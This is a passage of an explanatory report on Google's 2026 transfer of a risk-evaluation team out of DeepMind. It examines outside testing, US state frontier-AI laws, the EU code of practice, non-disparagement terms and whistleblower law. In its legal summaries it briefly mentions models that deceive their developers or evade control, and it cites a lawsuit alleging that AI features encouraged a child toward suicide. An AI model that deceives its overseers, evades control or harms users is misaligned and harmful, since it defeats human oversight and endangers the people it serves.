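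King and Richardson also introduced that February report together, in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Their teams could evidently cooperate while King's was in DeepMind and Richardson's was in a central department. This is mildly reassuring about the transfer, because King's staff may likewise manage to work with Gemini's developers from outside DeepMind. But it weakens Google's case for the move, since the responsibility teams didn't have to share a division to work together.

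### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

DeepMind's leaders once wanted legal independence from Google, which might have made such a transfer harder. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but DeepMind declined to reveal the board's members. The lab's managers then spent years seeking an independent legal structure because their research was sensitive, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

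They had suggested a partial spin-out or a legal form used by non-profit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board of mostly Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

If DeepMind had been autonomous, Google might have needed its agreement to move the responsibility team elsewhere, depending on the terms of that autonomy. But the team's evaluators would still have worked for the lab that builds Gemini, so they would not have been independent of the model's developers.

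### Activity and missed dangers

Google has defended both closeness and centralisation as better for safety, and either may be right for a particular team. But no known study of these moves measures whether evaluators found more or fewer dangers afterwards. The 500 reviews in 2023 and 350 red-team exercises in 2025 are different activities, and neither count measures how many serious problems the staff missed.

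A count of the problems reviewers found would help, but other changes would make it hard to interpret. The reviewers lost their founder at about the time Google split their team, and in 2025 the company rewrote the principles that guide its reviews. A fall in the count could also mean that products had become safer.

Suppose reviewers found serious problems in 20 projects in the year before a move and 10 in the year after. Google would also need to count the projects whose serious problems emerged only after launch. If that number rose from 5 to 15, the total would still be 25, but the share reviewers caught before launch would fall from 80% to 40%.

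## Checks on Google from outside the company and from its own staff

Only Google could calculate such a share, and it isn't known to publish how many serious problems its reviewers catch or miss. If King's team got worse at its job, somebody else would have to notice, such as an outside tester, a regulator or a Google employee. Oversight would also require the power to have the decline corrected.

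### Outside testers of Gemini

AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro, but it hasn't always received Google's models before release. TIME reported in August 2025 that AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release that March, too late for a bad result to delay the launch.

All this testing is voluntary. AISI has no legal power to demand a model from Google or stop a release, and private testers see only what Google agrees to show them.

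Outsiders test Gemini rather than Google's evaluators, but they could still detect a decline in the evaluators' work by comparing findings with them. Suppose AISI finds ten serious problems in one model, and Google's evaluators already knew about eight of them. If AISI finds ten in the next model and Google knew about only five, Google's testing has probably got worse, at least in the areas AISI covers. AISI would have to keep looking for the same kinds of problem, though, and neither organisation is known to publish such a comparison.

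Outside testers report their findings to Google's own staff. If King's evaluators have lost influence over the developers, a valuable finding from AISI could reach people who can't do much about it. But AISI is part of a government, so it can presumably alert ministers too.

### The laws that apply to Google

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large developers of the most powerful AI models. Each law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10^26 computing operations. Google easily exceeds the revenue threshold, and its largest Gemini models almost certainly exceed the computing threshold. Google has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

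| Rules | When they apply to Google | What outsiders can see | Maximum penalty | Must Google explain moving a risk team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation | Only if the move materially changes the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California |
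| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California, but auditors will also assess internal controls |
| EU code of practice | Signed in 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026 | A public summary where necessary, while EU officials see the full framework | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the EU's AI Act | To EU officials, if the move changes who is responsible for risk |

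SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when Google moved the team. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires Google to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. If Google makes a material modification to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law doesn't define a material modification.

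Google probably didn't have to justify moving King's team. The duty applies to changes in the framework, and Google's framework doesn't name the teams that assess risk, so the company could move the team without changing it. A company whose framework makes fewer commitments has less to explain when it reorganizes. If Google's framework had promised that CBRN evaluators would work inside the lab, the company would have had to change that promise and explain why.

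The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may make it harder for developers to be vague, because it requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. A regulator could reasonably object that Google's single paragraph on governance isn't detailed. But Google moved the team about four months before the Act takes effect, so even a detailed framework would only have to describe the new arrangement.

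The Act also lets a new state office adopt further reporting rules, which could include a duty to report changes to risk teams. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

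All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Google announced that its CBRN evaluators had the same access as before, knowing that they didn't, California's attorney general could sue. The spokesperson's remark that the move was strengthening the teams' ability to inform safety would be much harder to challenge, since the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The $1 million penalty would also be small for Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million in less than two minutes. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

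### What the state laws leave out

SB 53 requires Google to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. No separate safety report is known for Gemini 4 Carbon. If Carbon counted as such a model, Google had to publish a summary by the time it was released. But the summary can be part of a model card, so Google could comply with far less than the 90 pages it published on Argon.

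Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. A reportable incident generally has to involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Gemini's entry into three companies' systems in May apparently met none of these conditions, so officials are unlikely to learn from incident reports that a team has started asking worse questions.

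Google must send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Officials could compare successive summaries and ask Google to explain any decline in testing. The public couldn't make that comparison, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

The three laws do little to support the team's research on how chatbots affect people. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. If long conversations with Gemini deepened the depression of 95,000 users, the harm would come from thousands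 of separate conversations, so it probably wouldn't meet this definition.

Lawsuits may reveal more about that kind of harm. Parents in North Carolina have sued Google, alleging that AI features on a school laptop encouraged a seventh-grade girl to kill herself, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, which might show what its researchers knew and whom they told. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a settlement can keep the documents secret.

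### Independent audits from 2028

Illinois will be the first state to require an outsider to examine how a developer runs its safety work. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, Google will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Google and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

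Google must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the audit report to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", so an auditor would have good reason to ask whether King can delay a release and who can overrule her. Google will have 30 days after receiving the report to publish it with redactions.

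This is the most promising of the state rules for detecting a decline, but the first auditor will see the team more than a year after the transfer and will have no earlier audit for comparison. The auditor could ask for test records from the spring of 2026, when the team was still in DeepMind, if Google has kept them.

Google will also choose and pay the auditor, who will mainly check whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. If the framework is vague, Google will find it easy to comply with. The auditor can recommend improvements but can't order Google to give the evaluators more power or move them back to the lab.

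Other governments may follow. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the US government license organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study a similar scheme. Neither yet requires an audit of Google.

### The EU code of practice

The EU code covers who inside a company is responsible for risk in more detail than the state laws do. Kent Walker, whose division now includes King's team, announced in July 2025 that Google would sign the code. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines. A fine of 3% of Alphabet's turnover would be around $12 billion.

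A company that signs the code agrees to define who oversees systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives its leaders assurance that the work is adequate. One accepted way to comply is to put support and monitoring under an executive who doesn't also run research or product development.

By that standard, the transfer may have been an improvement, since Kavukcuoglu runs both research and Gemini's development, while Walker runs neither. It isn't publicly known whether Google treats King's team as part of its support and monitoring, so this is only a possible benefit. Under the code, management should also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, computing power and information. King promised her team much the same, and EU officials could ask Google for evidence that it has provided them.

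The framework a company prepares under the code must describe how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The company must send the full version to the Commission's AI Office, along with any updates and the reasons for them. If Google's version assigned duties to King's team as part of DeepMind, the transfer should have led to an update. The AI Office might then know Google's reasons for the move in more detail than anyone else outside the company. The public might never see those reasons, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to deal with the risks.

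The code requires independent outside evaluations in addition to the company's own. A company can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Few people can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, so the second exception could matter. Systemic risk can include harm to public health, so the code may cover some of the team's research on users that the state laws leave out.

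### The dispute over criticising Google

Most of these rules depend on documents that Google writes about itself. Employees are most likely to know when a document leaves something out, but many at DeepMind have signed lifetime non-disparagement terms.

In early November 2026, The Washington Post reported that DeepMind employees were petitioning Google to remove these terms. Wilkins reports that dozens had joined an internal discussion of the terms and that some invoked George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that the public "deserves to know" about the technology's harms and often has no other way to find out.

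Google replied that it has begun removing the terms from new contracts and doesn't plan to enforce them against former staff. According to The A.V. Club, Google hasn't updated the old contracts. A spokesperson told the Post that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

A non-disparagement term differs from a duty to keep secrets. Google has good reason to stop a former evaluator from publishing a test that shows how to get weapons advice out of Gemini. But if she says only that Google's testing became careless after September 2026, she reveals no secret yet may still break a promise not to disparage the company.

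Such terms also distort what outsiders hear. Suppose ten evaluators leave King's team, and five of them think its testing has got worse. If all ten obey their contracts, only the five who are satisfied can give their opinion. A journalist or legislator who asked them would hear only approval, from people with direct knowledge of the team's work. Unhappy staff can still speak anonymously, as they did in August, but then others can't judge how much they knew or what they had to gain.

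The terms don't silence everyone. Sofia Liguori, the former DeepMind engineer who objected to Google's military work, began speaking publicly before Google announced that it wouldn't enforce them. She had always been prepared to lose her job, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different". People with less money saved or less confidence in their evidence would probably have kept quiet.

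Google's reply reduces that risk for people who have left but doesn't remove it. The company could change its plans under new management or after an especially damaging interview. A former employee might persuade a court to hold Google to its announcement, but she would have to pay lawyers to argue the case.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2024 and went further. It promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual, Quartz reported. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a former employee who said OpenAI offered a release from some terms but only an assurance that it "does not intend to enforce" others. Unlike a release, that assurance leaves the obligation in the contract. Google could settle most of the argument by sending its current and former staff a one-page release.

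A union might also make it easier for staff to speak up, because it can raise a complaint without revealing who made it. Fortune (2026) reported that in May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported in December that a vote was approaching on whether the union would represent 1,200 staff in London. But the campaign is mostly about military uses of AI, and King's team may no longer be in the group the union would represent.

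### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower law protects some reports regardless of the employee's contract. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes King's CBRN evaluators in California, but perhaps not their colleagues who study lonely users.

Google can't punish covered employees for reporting certain problems to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over them, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employees need reasonable cause to believe either that Google's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules on frameworks and reports. The second ground would be more useful in a gradual decline, because an evaluator whose manager told her to skip a test promised in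 the framework could report it without proving that anyone was in danger.

The law also requires Google to let these employees raise such concerns anonymously inside the company. Whoever reports a concern must get monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them. Some of King's staff therefore have a legal way to bring these concerns to directors, though Google isn't known to have given the team a way to bring them its ordinary findings. Those directors may be Google's rather than Alphabet's, depending on which company counts as the developer.

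Employees who suffer retaliation in California can sue, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. If they show that their report contributed to the punishment, Google must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois will have similar protections from 2027, but only its attorney general can enforce the Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general employment law protects some reports of danger to the public.

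Staff in London depend mainly on UK law, which voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show something like a crime, a broken legal obligation or a danger to health or safety. Workers can get protection more easily for telling an employer or an official regulator than for telling a newspaper. The British government plans further limits on gagging clauses, but these concern harassment and discrimination, as Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026) explains, and wouldn't help someone worried about a weapons test.

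The August complaints would have been hard to fit under any of these protections. SB 53 doesn't cover interviews with journalists, and a fear that a reorganisation will weaken safety isn't yet evidence of a danger or a broken rule. Suppose an evaluator in California later finds that her team gets each model four days before launch instead of the four weeks it used to get. If Google had promised four weeks in its framework, she could report the breach to the attorney general. If it had promised only adequate testing, she would have to show that four days wasn't adequate, perhaps before anyone knew what the team had missed.
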